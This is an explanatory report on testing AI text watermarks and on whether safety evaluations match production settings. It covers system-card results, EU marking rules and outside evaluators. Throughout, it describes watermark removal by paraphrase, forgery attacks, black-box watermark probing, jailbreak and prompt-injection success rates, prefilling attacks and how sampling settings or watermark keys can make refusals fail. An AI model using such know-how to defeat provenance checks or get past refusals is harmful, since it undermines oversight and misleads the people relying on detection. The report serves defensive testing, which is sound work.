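*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text using thresholds that ignored text length. The detector returned "uncertain" for any score between 0.47 and 0.53, and 24 of 30 freshly watermarked texts (80 percent) fell into that range. But a 200-token text that scores 0.52 is about three standard errors above chance, and the detector would still label it uncertain. The 80 percent figure therefore partly reflects the width of the range and is weak evidence about how often the mark was present.

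A red team should report how often the detector returns each of its three verdicts (marked, unmarked and uncertain) for both marked and unmarked text. Error rates alone are not enough, because a detector that always returned "uncertain" would make no errors but would be useless.

### False alarms on human writing

The safest human-written test texts are those whose origin the tester can document, such as essays written before chatbots existed. They should cover the languages and genres in which people will use the detector. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 such texts with no false alarms to claim a rate below one in 1,000.

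Even a low false-positive rate matters when people wrote most of the texts being checked. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which came from a watermarked model. If the detector catches 59 percent of those 500 and has a 1 percent false-positive rate, it correctly flags 295 essays and wrongly flags 95, so about a quarter of the accused students are innocent.

Tamim and Khan got false alarms on 10 of 184 (5.4 percent) human-written texts that another model had paraphrased. If the texts were long, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 30 layers and 200 tokens, a score above 0.53 would be more than four standard errors from the expected value. Very short texts, repeated phrases or a software fault are more likely causes, and a tester would need to check each before attributing the false alarms to the watermark.

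Human writing that a model has edited is harder to classify. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few to detect it. The test set should include both heavily edited and lightly corrected texts, and record how many words the model chose in each. These results should be reported separately, because neither a positive nor a negative detection is simply right or wrong.

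An unwatermarked model can also pick up a watermark from a model it converses with. In *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) had a watermarked model converse with an unwatermarked one and ran the detector on the unwatermarked model's replies. They used two small open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and set the false-positive rate at 1 percent. When they joined five replies into one text, the detector flagged 10 to 18 percent of these texts under a green-list watermark and 6 to 8 percent under Aaronson's.

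The unwatermarked model had reused phrases from the text it was answering, and those phrases still matched the key. The effect was much weaker in the larger GPT-4o, at no more than about 2.5 percent. Results varied a lot among the three keys, and the study didn't test SynthID. Still, agents often read and quote other models' output, so a red team should test an unwatermarked model on marked and unmarked versions of the same material. Khachaturov and colleagues found that the false marks disappeared when the software ignored sequences already in the prompt.

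### After ordinary editing

Replacing one word can spoil several values, because the detector uses each token as context for the next four. If an editor replaces a share δ of tokens at random, the share of the signal that remains is

(1 − δ)⁵

since a value survives only if its own token and the four before it do. The detector can't tell which values have survived, so the spoiled ones add noise. The length needed for the same confidence therefore grows with the inverse square of the remaining signal.

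| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Length needed, compared with unedited text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 33% | 9.3 times |

Delbianco and colleagues confirmed the formula in a one-layer simulation. They also found that a detector that uses reference texts for unedited writing can fail badly on edited writing. It was supposed to reject 10 percent of marked texts, but it rejected between 80 and 99.8 percent after 15 percent of the tokens were randomly replaced. With suitable reference texts, most of these verdicts become "uncertain" instead. At 200 tokens and 10 percent replacement, results were inconclusive for about two-thirds of the marked texts.

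Real edits are rarely scattered at random. Rewriting one 20-token sentence in a 200-token answer spoils about 24 values per layer, or 12 percent, while replacing 20 scattered tokens would spoil about 41 percent. A red team should therefore test the watermark on real proofreading, shortened excerpts and documents that mix watermarked and human text, then plot the share of each verdict against the amount of editing.

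Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but a complete rewrite will. Published tests of SynthID-Text are consistent with this. Jovanović and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of attempts to paraphrase texts of about 1,000 tokens removed the watermark and kept the meaning, with the detector set to a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. In Tamim and Khan's test, the detector missed 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts it had initially flagged. The watermark can therefore help identify text that people copy with few changes, but it can't stop someone from hiding a text's origin.

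### Forged marks

A forged watermark could make a harmful text appear to come from a model that didn't write it. Jovanović and colleagues tried to forge SynthID-Text on a copy of Llama 2 7B. They counted an attempt as successful only if the text was well written and a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 identified it as watermarked. They succeeded in 4 percent of attempts at first and 15 percent with more effort, compared with over 80 percent for two older green-list watermarks. Using the trained Bayesian detector reduced the 15 percent to 5 percent. The forgeries also left statistical traces that a separate test could find.

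These results are from 2024, and the researchers hadn't tailored their attack to SynthID-Text, so 15 percent isn't an upper limit. An operator can ask specialists to repeat the published attacks on a test copy with a disposable key, so that the production key isn't exposed.

Someone can also misuse a genuine mark. Carnegie Mellon University's *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits, but Leading Strategies Come With Tradeoffs* describes how a small edit can make a marked text false or offensive while the detector still flags it. A positive result means the model probably wrote much of the text, but it doesn't show that the model wrote any particular sentence. An investigator who finds Claude's mark in a harmful text therefore still needs other evidence that Claude wrote the harmful part.

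### What outsiders can test during the preview

Anthropic's detector was in private preview in December 2026. Independent researchers, regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that must check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't use it. One argument for restricting access is that people could learn to evade a public detector by querying it repeatedly.

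Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims about Claude's watermark by what it would take to check them. Anyone can inspect the text for hidden characters and count the tokens, and the results so far agree with Anthropic's statement that the watermark adds neither. Anyone can also test the public SynthID-Text code on open models, but those tests don't reveal Claude's settings. Measuring the effect on Claude's quality would require matching outputs with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can supply. Checking that the keys don't identify customers would require an independent audit.

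Researchers without the key can sometimes detect that a watermark exists. Under a fixed key, the same context always favours the same tokens, so a tester can send thousands of similar prompts and look for preferences that depend on the preceding words. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (ETH Zurich, 2024) detected SynthID-Text on a local copy of Gemma 7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. It found no reliable evidence of a watermark on the Gemini 1.5 API, which agreed with Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website carried the mark.

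The same company's models had a watermark in one product and apparently none in another, so a tester who used the API to check the app would have got the wrong answer. The negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one, because the test can miss a watermark if it wrongly estimates how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. In principle, outsiders could run a similar test on Claude's six older models at default and non-default settings. It would take many queries, and a negative result at the default settings would mean that the test doesn't work on Claude's version.

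A red team may be able to use a detector without seeing its scores. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Gemini's detector gave users only a yes-or-no result. With only that result, a red team can measure detection and false-alarm rates at the operator's threshold, but it can't choose its own false-positive rate, combine scores from several short replies or see how close a text came to the threshold.

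### A test matrix

| Property | What to vary | What to record | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Model, product, cloud host and key period; temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time | Detection rate compared with default settings | Detector, or thousands of queries for a statistical test |
| Detection rate | Length, language, and prose, factual answers or code | Share detected at a fixed false-positive rate | Detector scores and unmarked text |
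| False alarms | Human writing by language and genre; unmarked text from the same model and others | Share of each verdict | Detector and texts of known origin |
| Carry-over | Marked and unmarked versions of the material a model reads | Difference in flagged replies | Detector and an unwatermarked model |
| Editing | Proofreading, excerpts, mixed documents, paraphrase and translation | Share of each verdict by amount of editing | Detector |
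| Forgery | Published attacks, run by specialists | Share of forgeries the detector accepts | Operator's test copy with a disposable key |

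## What do developers disclose and what do rules require about test conditions?

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a long document published with a new model. Cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 show that many of their tests leave out prompts and safeguards used in the deployed products. European law now requires developers to mark AI-generated text, usually with a watermark. Neither that rule nor its supporting code of practice calls for repeating the safety tests with the watermark on.

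### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of weights offered in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted organisations and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Unless otherwise noted, Anthropic tested the final model rather than an earlier version from training.

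Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first through the API with no system prompt and separately with a near-final version of the claude.ai chatbot's system prompt. Thinking was on in both conditions because customers can't turn it off. In both, Anthropic left out safeguards that it adds in production, such as real-time probes. The table shows how often the replies did not help with the requested harm.

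| Model | API, no system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 came last of the four without a system prompt and practically tied for first with one. Adding the prompt cut its failure rate from 5.33 to 0.47 percent without changing the weights. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 0.34 percent. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 60 to 94 percent with the prompt, though the margins of error were 14 and 7 points.

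Anthropic graded strictly, so the 5.33 percent includes replies that discouraged drug use but still gave practical details. Neither column exactly matches what users get, because claude.ai also has production safeguards, and companies that build on the API often write their own system prompts, which could make the model safer or less safe.

Anthropic's description of these two conditions doesn't give a temperature, and it refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method. According to TechSpot, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the first new Claude models to carry a text watermark. The description doesn't mention the watermark, so readers can't tell from it whether the tested replies were watermarked.

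Other tests in the same card kept the safeguards on. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, sent 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity queries to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. That result applies to the product with its safeguards, so it can't be compared directly with the 94.67 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mixes conditions.

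| OpenAI's test | What surrounded the model |
| --- | --- |
| Difficult requests based on real conversations | No system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | No production safeguards |
| Deception during coding tasks | No standard developer prompt |
| Requests from users under 18 | Under-18 protections on |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | Safeguards on |
| Workplace tasks on a computer | With and without a confirmation policy |

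OpenAI says it leaves out system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. But test conditions can change how two models compare. One such condition is the confirmation policy, which specifies when an agent should get the user's approval, for instance before a purchase. Without the policy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised payments in 18.8 percent of cases, 5.5 times Astra's 3.4 percent. With it, the rates were 8.0 and 3.0 percent, a ratio of 2.7. Most of Sol's improvement came from unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. The second comparison is more relevant to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, because users get the policy by default.

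The card also reports two results on prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks. In Gray Swan's test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent. Repetition alone can't explain the gap, because 15 attempts at a failure rate of 0.21 percent give at most about a 3 percent chance of a failure, so the attacks or the scoring must also have differed. Gray Swan's figure is more useful for judging the risk from a persistent attacker, and it came from a version with safeguards on.

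OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, to predict how Astra would behave once OpenAI staff began using it. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The tasks are much closer to real use than an invented benchmark, but OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so the result is only indirect evidence about the public product.

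OpenAI compares Astra with the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ from those it published at launch. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on September 22, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The card's change log doesn't explain the mistake, so outsiders can't check whether their own setups share it.

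### Settings that customers can no longer change

Outside testers of Fable 5.1 have almost no choice of sampling settings, whatever temperature Anthropic used internally. According to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, temperature must be 1.0 if set, and top-p must be 0.99 if set. Customers can't set both in one request, and the model doesn't support top-k. LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that other values return an error. Thinking is also always on in the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page.

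Returning an error is better for testers than accepting a temperature and ignoring it, as DeepSeek does, because the error prevents them from mistaking a sampled reply for a greedy one. Fixed settings also mean that API testers and API customers sample at the same temperature. They also avoid a problem with six older Claude models, whose watermark may become unreliable when a user changes the settings.

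But fixed settings make standard safety benchmarks harder to use. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests, use greedy decoding by default. Their scripts would have to drop that setting to run on Fable 5.1, and the new scores would not be comparable with older greedy ones. HarmBench also limits replies to 512 tokens and JailbreakBench to 150, which may cut off a reasoning model before it answers.

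| Test | Temperature | Length limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench default | 0 | 512 tokens |
| JailbreakBench default | 0 | 150 tokens |
| Fable 5.1, as customers can run it | 1.0 | up to 128,000 tokens |

Fable 5.1 also rejects requests that supply the first words of its reply. Qi and colleagues supplied such openings to show that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on this model, but attackers who rely on the API can't use the technique either.

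The choice between the two permitted top-p settings, 0.99 and unset, could still affect a search for rare failures. Suppose the model opens with "Sorry" 99.5 percent of the time and "Sure" 0.5 percent. At a top-p of 0.99, "Sorry" alone meets the threshold, so "Sure" never appears. If leaving top-p unset means no limit, "Sure" appears about once in 200 replies. A red team should therefore record which setting it used.

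### The EU rule on marking text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of costs and the state of the art. The European Commission lists this requirement among the rules that apply from 2 August 2026.

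The duty to mark text falls on the provider of the system, who may not be the company that trained the model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that a business that builds another company's model into its own branded product may count as its provider. That business may then have to mark text even though someone else runs the decoding software.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out how providers can meet their legal duty, though following it doesn't conclusively prove that they have. Signing is voluntary, but companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories must follow measures introduced by "will", while those introduced by "encouraged" or "may" are optional. About 190 organisations have signed, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI (Bergmann,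 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*).

Under the code, most types of content need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark text of more than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable than in long documents. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, a simple detector missed most watermarked prose of that length. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on texts of varied length and content, but the code doesn't set a maximum.

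The marking must also survive common changes such as paraphrasing and translation, as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters for text because paraphrasing usually removes SynthID-Text's watermark. Because detection is less reliable in plain text, providers may temporarily restrict the detector to verified experts, including researchers, journalists and regulators. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a common way of sending a text to the right company's detector.

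Signatories have to test their marking and detection before they release a system and regularly afterwards, under conditions "representative of real-world use". Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own. They can also choose to hire independent experts to attack the watermark.

These tests check whether people can identify the text. A signatory could meet all of them without checking whether the watermark changes the model's refusals or tool calls. Neither the code's four commitments for providers nor Article 50(2) requires rerunning the model's safety tests.

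A company that uses another developer's model can rely on that developer's watermark tests if the watermark meets the code's requirements, but the company remains legally responsible. If it samples at a lower temperature than the developer does, the watermark will be weaker, and the developer's results could greatly overstate how well it works in the company's service, even if they are accurate for the developer's own.

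### Rules on safety testing

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify the temperature or inference engine for these tests, or whether watermarking should be on.

A second voluntary EU code, published in July 2025 for general-purpose AI models, is more detailed. Under its safety chapter, signatories should match their tests to the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding and tools. This is mainly meant to keep a weak test setup from hiding what a model can do. The expected context arguably includes the production sampler and watermark too, but a developer could reasonably read the examples more narrowly. Anthropic lists this code among the rules that its internal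 compliance framework covers.

The same chapter calls for signatories to update their risk assessment if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. A watermark could in principle meet that condition, but the developer would need evidence that it had changed the model's behaviour. The most direct way to get that evidence is to rerun the safety tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026 and says consistent practice in this area is only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the agency to consider research on how reliably agents behave, which a single benchmark score can't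 measure.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting model evaluations. It too is voluntary, and it initially covers chemical and biological risks, not refusal benchmarks or agent tests. A developer can currently change its sampler and publish the old safety scores without breaking any of these reporting standards.

### Who can test from the inside?

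Customers can't compare Claude's refusals with and without its watermark, but a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

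METR could probably run the watermark comparison if Anthropic's own risk teams can, because the test doesn't require customer data or the architecture. The lack of customer data would be a bigger problem when looking for faults like the 2025 sampling bugs, which were first discovered in users' conversations. METR's announced access doesn't mean it has tested the sampler or plans to.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

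OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them, depending on the task, some of the resources its own researchers use, including model versions from training, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length.

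| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining the model's internals |

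OpenAI says this first phase focuses on models during training and internal use, so none of the four mainly studies the public product's decoding pipeline. Transluce comes closest, because its assessment of test coverage could include whether the tests use the product's settings. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

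Critics argue that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support both of its objections.

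These limits matter for decoding because relevant facts may not appear in any safety report. An engineer who maintains the servers may know of a workaround, or know that two products use different samplers, when the safety team does not. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

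OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Both sides intend to hold a second Transluce assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

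## When should a test copy production, and when should it depart from it?

There is no rule for how closely a safety test has to match the product, so developers have to decide for themselves. Some researchers want them to retest whenever the sampling software changes. That could be expensive, and for some questions the production settings are the wrong ones to test.

### The case for copying production

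A failure rate applies to the particular system tested. Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 11 times as often without the claude.ai system prompt as with it, so a rate measured in one condition would be badly wrong for the other.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks them to reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical. For example, a test of a customer-service assistant should use prompts and conversations like those of real customers. The guidance calls this external validity and notes that the EU's code for general-purpose models also requires it.

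According to TechRadar's *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, Lasso Security wants developers to reassess a model whenever they introduce a watermark or change the watermark's configuration or key, though it doesn't oppose watermarking. The company adds that a weakened refusal matters more when the model can also act through tools.

The three kinds of change probably aren't equally risky. Verma and colleagues found that weak watermarks left models' safety behaviour largely intact but were hard to detect, while stronger ones were detectable and changed behaviour more. A developer who strengthens a watermark therefore has more reason to retest than one who only replaces the key.

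Copying the whole pipeline also covers parts that nobody thought to list. *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum* describes another Lasso Security study, which measured how much the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, affects results under attack. The article argues that the harness can determine whether an agent is secure, though developers often treat it as neutral. Similarly, a tester who copied only the published settings would have missed Anthropic's faulty top-k routine of 2025.

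### The case against a general duty

Production rarely stays the same for long. Batch sizes change from minute to minute, so even the operator can't exactly reproduce how the service ran yesterday. Companies that build on another developer's model may not know when it changes. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* points out that a provider's update can alter an application's behaviour even when the application's code stays the same.

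The number of configurations also grows quickly. A developer that runs four products on three kinds of chip has 12 combinations to test, or 144 a year if it changes the watermark key every month. The network lists cost control among its design principles and says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Outside testers may already be testing production. United Nations University describes Claude's watermark as a single worldwide behaviour, so a tester in any country gets marked text. But outsiders lack the access to switch the watermark off and find out whether it caused a failure. Only the developer can do that, and the developer's internal test software may differ from the live service.

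Comparing models is another reason to depart from production settings. If two models run at their own production temperatures, a difference in refusals could come from their training or the temperature. A customer choosing between two products doesn't need to separate these causes, but a researcher studying the training needs to hold the settings constant.

Even then, identical settings can be unfair. If Howard and colleagues had kept Llama's usual top-p at temperature 2, the garbled text would have made the model's refusal rate meaningless. The network recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but standardising how models generate them more or less strictly depending on the test's purpose. Its guidance mainly concerns capability tests and excludes red-teaming, refusal tests and agents, so applying it to those is an extrapolation.

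The costs are a good reason not to repeat every test after every change, but a weak reason never to test the configuration that users get.

### How far a guarantee about averages reaches

Some decoding changes are proven to preserve the model's probabilities. Standard speculative decoding preserves them on every run, so it can't change the average refusal rate if the code is correct. A non-distortionary watermark preserves them only on average over all keys, so the refusal rate can still depend on which key is in use.

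How far the refusal rate under one key strays from that average depends on whether the key pushes different requests in the same direction. Suppose a test contains n borderline requests. If the refusal probability of each varies between keys with a standard deviation of s, and the variations for any two requests have a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the overall refusal rate = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

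The table shows this for 1,000 requests that the model refuses 70 percent of the time. With a 30-layer SynthID watermark, s is about 46 percentage points if the first word determines whether the model refuses.

| Correlation between requests | Variation in the overall refusal rate between keys |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 15 points |
| 1 | 46 points |

If the correlation were 0, the key's effects on different requests would be unrelated and mostly cancel out, while at 1 every reply would get the same scores at its first word. The true value depends on the model and the software, and a developer can estimate it by running the same requests under several keys. Most harmful requests are also less borderline than these. If only 5 percent of a test set were borderline and the key didn't affect the rest, the 46 points would shrink to 2.3.

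Individual requests can still be a problem even when the average is steady. Suppose a model without a watermark complies with a request 5 percent of the time. In the same simplified example, about 5 percent of keys would make the model comply with that request almost every time. Someone who found a request that worked under the current key could post it online, and it would work for nearly everyone until the operator changed the key.

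Changing the key would stop most of these requests from working and make others succeed. A developer who then reran only its list of known failures would see an improvement, even if the product was no safer. Testing after a key change therefore requires new requests as well as old ones.

The proof also doesn't cover mistakes in the code, but a developer can check for these with little compute and without harmful requests or a judge. The developer can run one sampling step under 10,000 random keys and count how often each token appears. If "Sure" should appear 30 percent of the time, the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points. A three-candidate tournament raises that share to about 32 percent, a difference of more than four standard errors.

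The guarantee is a good reason to run a smaller test after a key change than before release, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Tests that look for the most a model can do

A test of dangerous capability might measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Production settings can give false reassurance in such a test, because the model may refuse or run out of tokens on a task it could complete under other conditions.

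Evaluators therefore use capability elicitation, which means drawing the best performance they can from a trained model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists methods such as better prompts, access to a command line, and generating many answers and keeping the best. The institute cites research in which the improvement from such techniques matched the gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

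Guidelines from METR (2024) give three reasons to test more than the model as released. Someone could steal or modify the weights, many users will try many approaches, and a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

METR classes refusals as "spurious" failures, along with bugs and wrong token limits, because a little extra training could probably remove them. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A refusal benchmark counts the same refusal as a good result. Both approaches suit their purpose, but because of this difference, a capability score shouldn't be read as the rate at which the public product causes harm.

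Evaluators also commonly allow several attempts per task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found reports of "pass@5" scores, which credit a model if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 20 percent of the time would pass 67 percent of the time. With a Gumbel-max watermark that uses the same key for each attempt, all five answers would be the same, so the pass rate, averaged over keys, would stay at 20 percent. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should switch off such a watermark or use a new key for each attempt.

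An elicited score is strictly a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone with more time might get more out of it, but evaluators often treat it as an upper bound on risk. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release. It tests which elicitation techniques can recover abilities that models were trained to hide behind a password.

One remedy is to add a safety margin for later improvements, as METR (2024) proposes in a separate report. METR used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large those improvements might be. Those models are long out of date, and METR calls its estimates rough. It also describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tested in a full evaluation.

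If a model can't do a dangerous task even with strong elicitation and a generous margin, the developer has little reason to repeat the capability test for every production sampler. If the model can do it, safety depends on refusals and other safeguards, and the developer has to measure how often those fail on the system that users can reach. The Future of Life Institute reads the EU code as asking for elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. For instance, someone who steals the weights can change the sampler, while an ordinary customer may not be able to.

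### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't control the production pipeline. Each user chooses the inference engine, temperature and compression, and can remove any watermark. The developer's recommended settings are worth testing because many people will use them, but the results won't cover users who choose different settings.

A reasonable test includes the recommended settings, the defaults of the main engines, common compressed versions, and temperatures high enough to make refusals unreliable. It should sample the same number of replies from each configuration. Otherwise, the configuration with the most replies may look the least safe, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison of attacks.

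Reporting the worst result from several configurations can also overstate the failure rate. Suppose ten configurations all have a true failure rate of 5 percent, and a tester sends each one 200 independent requests. The highest measured rate would average about 7.4 percent by chance alone. The tester should therefore rerun the worst configuration on new requests before reporting its failure rate.

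No set of sampling settings can cover people who retrain the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests testing a model with stand-ins at least as dangerous as the real users, but says that a developer probably can't do this for everyone who might improve an open model. It suggests forecasting improvements, or testing a fixed, conservative setup and repeating the test as conditions change. A later test may reveal a danger, but the developer can't recall weights that are already public, so much of this work has to happen before release.

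### Settings that customers can choose

For a model behind an API, the developer decides which settings customers can change. If the API accepts temperatures from 0 to 1, an attacker can use any value in that range, so testing only the default won't show the highest risk.

The developer should report the failure rate at the default settings, which most customers will probably use, and the highest confirmed rate within the permitted range. Testing only the two ends of the range isn't enough because the settings interact, as temperature and top-p do in the burglary example. Three temperatures, three top-p values and two top-k values already give 18 combinations. A small test can screen them all, and a larger one can check the worst combinations.

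Some settings have too many possible values to test in a grid. For example, customers who can supply their own output format can write one that doesn't allow a refusal. The red team has to search for harmful formats the same way it searches for harmful prompts.

Limiting the sampling settings customers can use makes testing easier. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has only two sampling options to test. But customers lose some control, and the system prompts and tools they supply still vary.

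### An illustrative policy for adding a watermark

Suppose a developer adds a SynthID-type watermark to a chatbot that can use tools. The policy below is invented, and its numbers would need adjusting for a real product.

| Event | Test | When to rerun everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release with the watermark | All safety tests on the release configuration with its production key, plus unwatermarked runs with different seeds | Not applicable |
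| Change to the sampler | 300 harmful requests under the old and new samplers, with eight keys including the production key | Compliance rises by more than 3 points on average, or by more than 7 under the production key |
| Change of key only | 300 harmful requests under the old and new keys, some of them fresh | Compliance rises by more than 7 points |
| No known change | The sampler test's 300 requests each month on the live service | Compliance is more than 7 points above the release result |

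The full test covers refusals, prompt injection and realistic agent tasks, with safeguards on. The sampler test is paired and needs 300 × 8 × 2 = 4,800 replies. A full test of 100,000 replies would be about 20 times as large, not counting human red-teaming.

To see whether the limits make sense, suppose that churn is 18 percent and that the effect of a sampler change varies between keys with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the sampling noise is independent from key to key, the average shift has a standard error of

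√((0.18/300 + 0.03²)/8) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

A harmless change would then cross the 3-point limit about 1 percent of the time, and a true average rise of 5 points would cross it about 93 percent of the time. If a change raised compliance by 12.5 points with 23.5 percent churn, as in Lasso Security's largest reported effect, the limit for the production key would trigger a full rerun about 98 percent of the time.

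Smaller effects are harder to catch. A true average rise of exactly 3 points would cross the first limit only half the time. The standard deviation of 3 points between keys is also a guess. If it were 8 points, harmless changes would cross the first limit about 16 percent of the time. The developer should therefore measure this variation before release by running part of the full test under several keys.

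Repeated small changes could also add up. If five updates in a row each raised average compliance by 2 points, the total rise would be 10 points, yet there would be a 27 percent chance that no single measured rise crossed the 3-point limit, assuming independent errors. Comparing each new version with the original release as well as its predecessor would make the total rise much less likely to go unnoticed.

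The 300 requests also provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 replies, and repeating them under eight keys doesn't make them 2,400 independent requests. Attackers will invent requests that the set doesn't contain. Single requests also don't show how an agent behaves over a long task, so testers should run a small set of complete agent tasks after any change that affects tool calls, even if refusals haven't changed.
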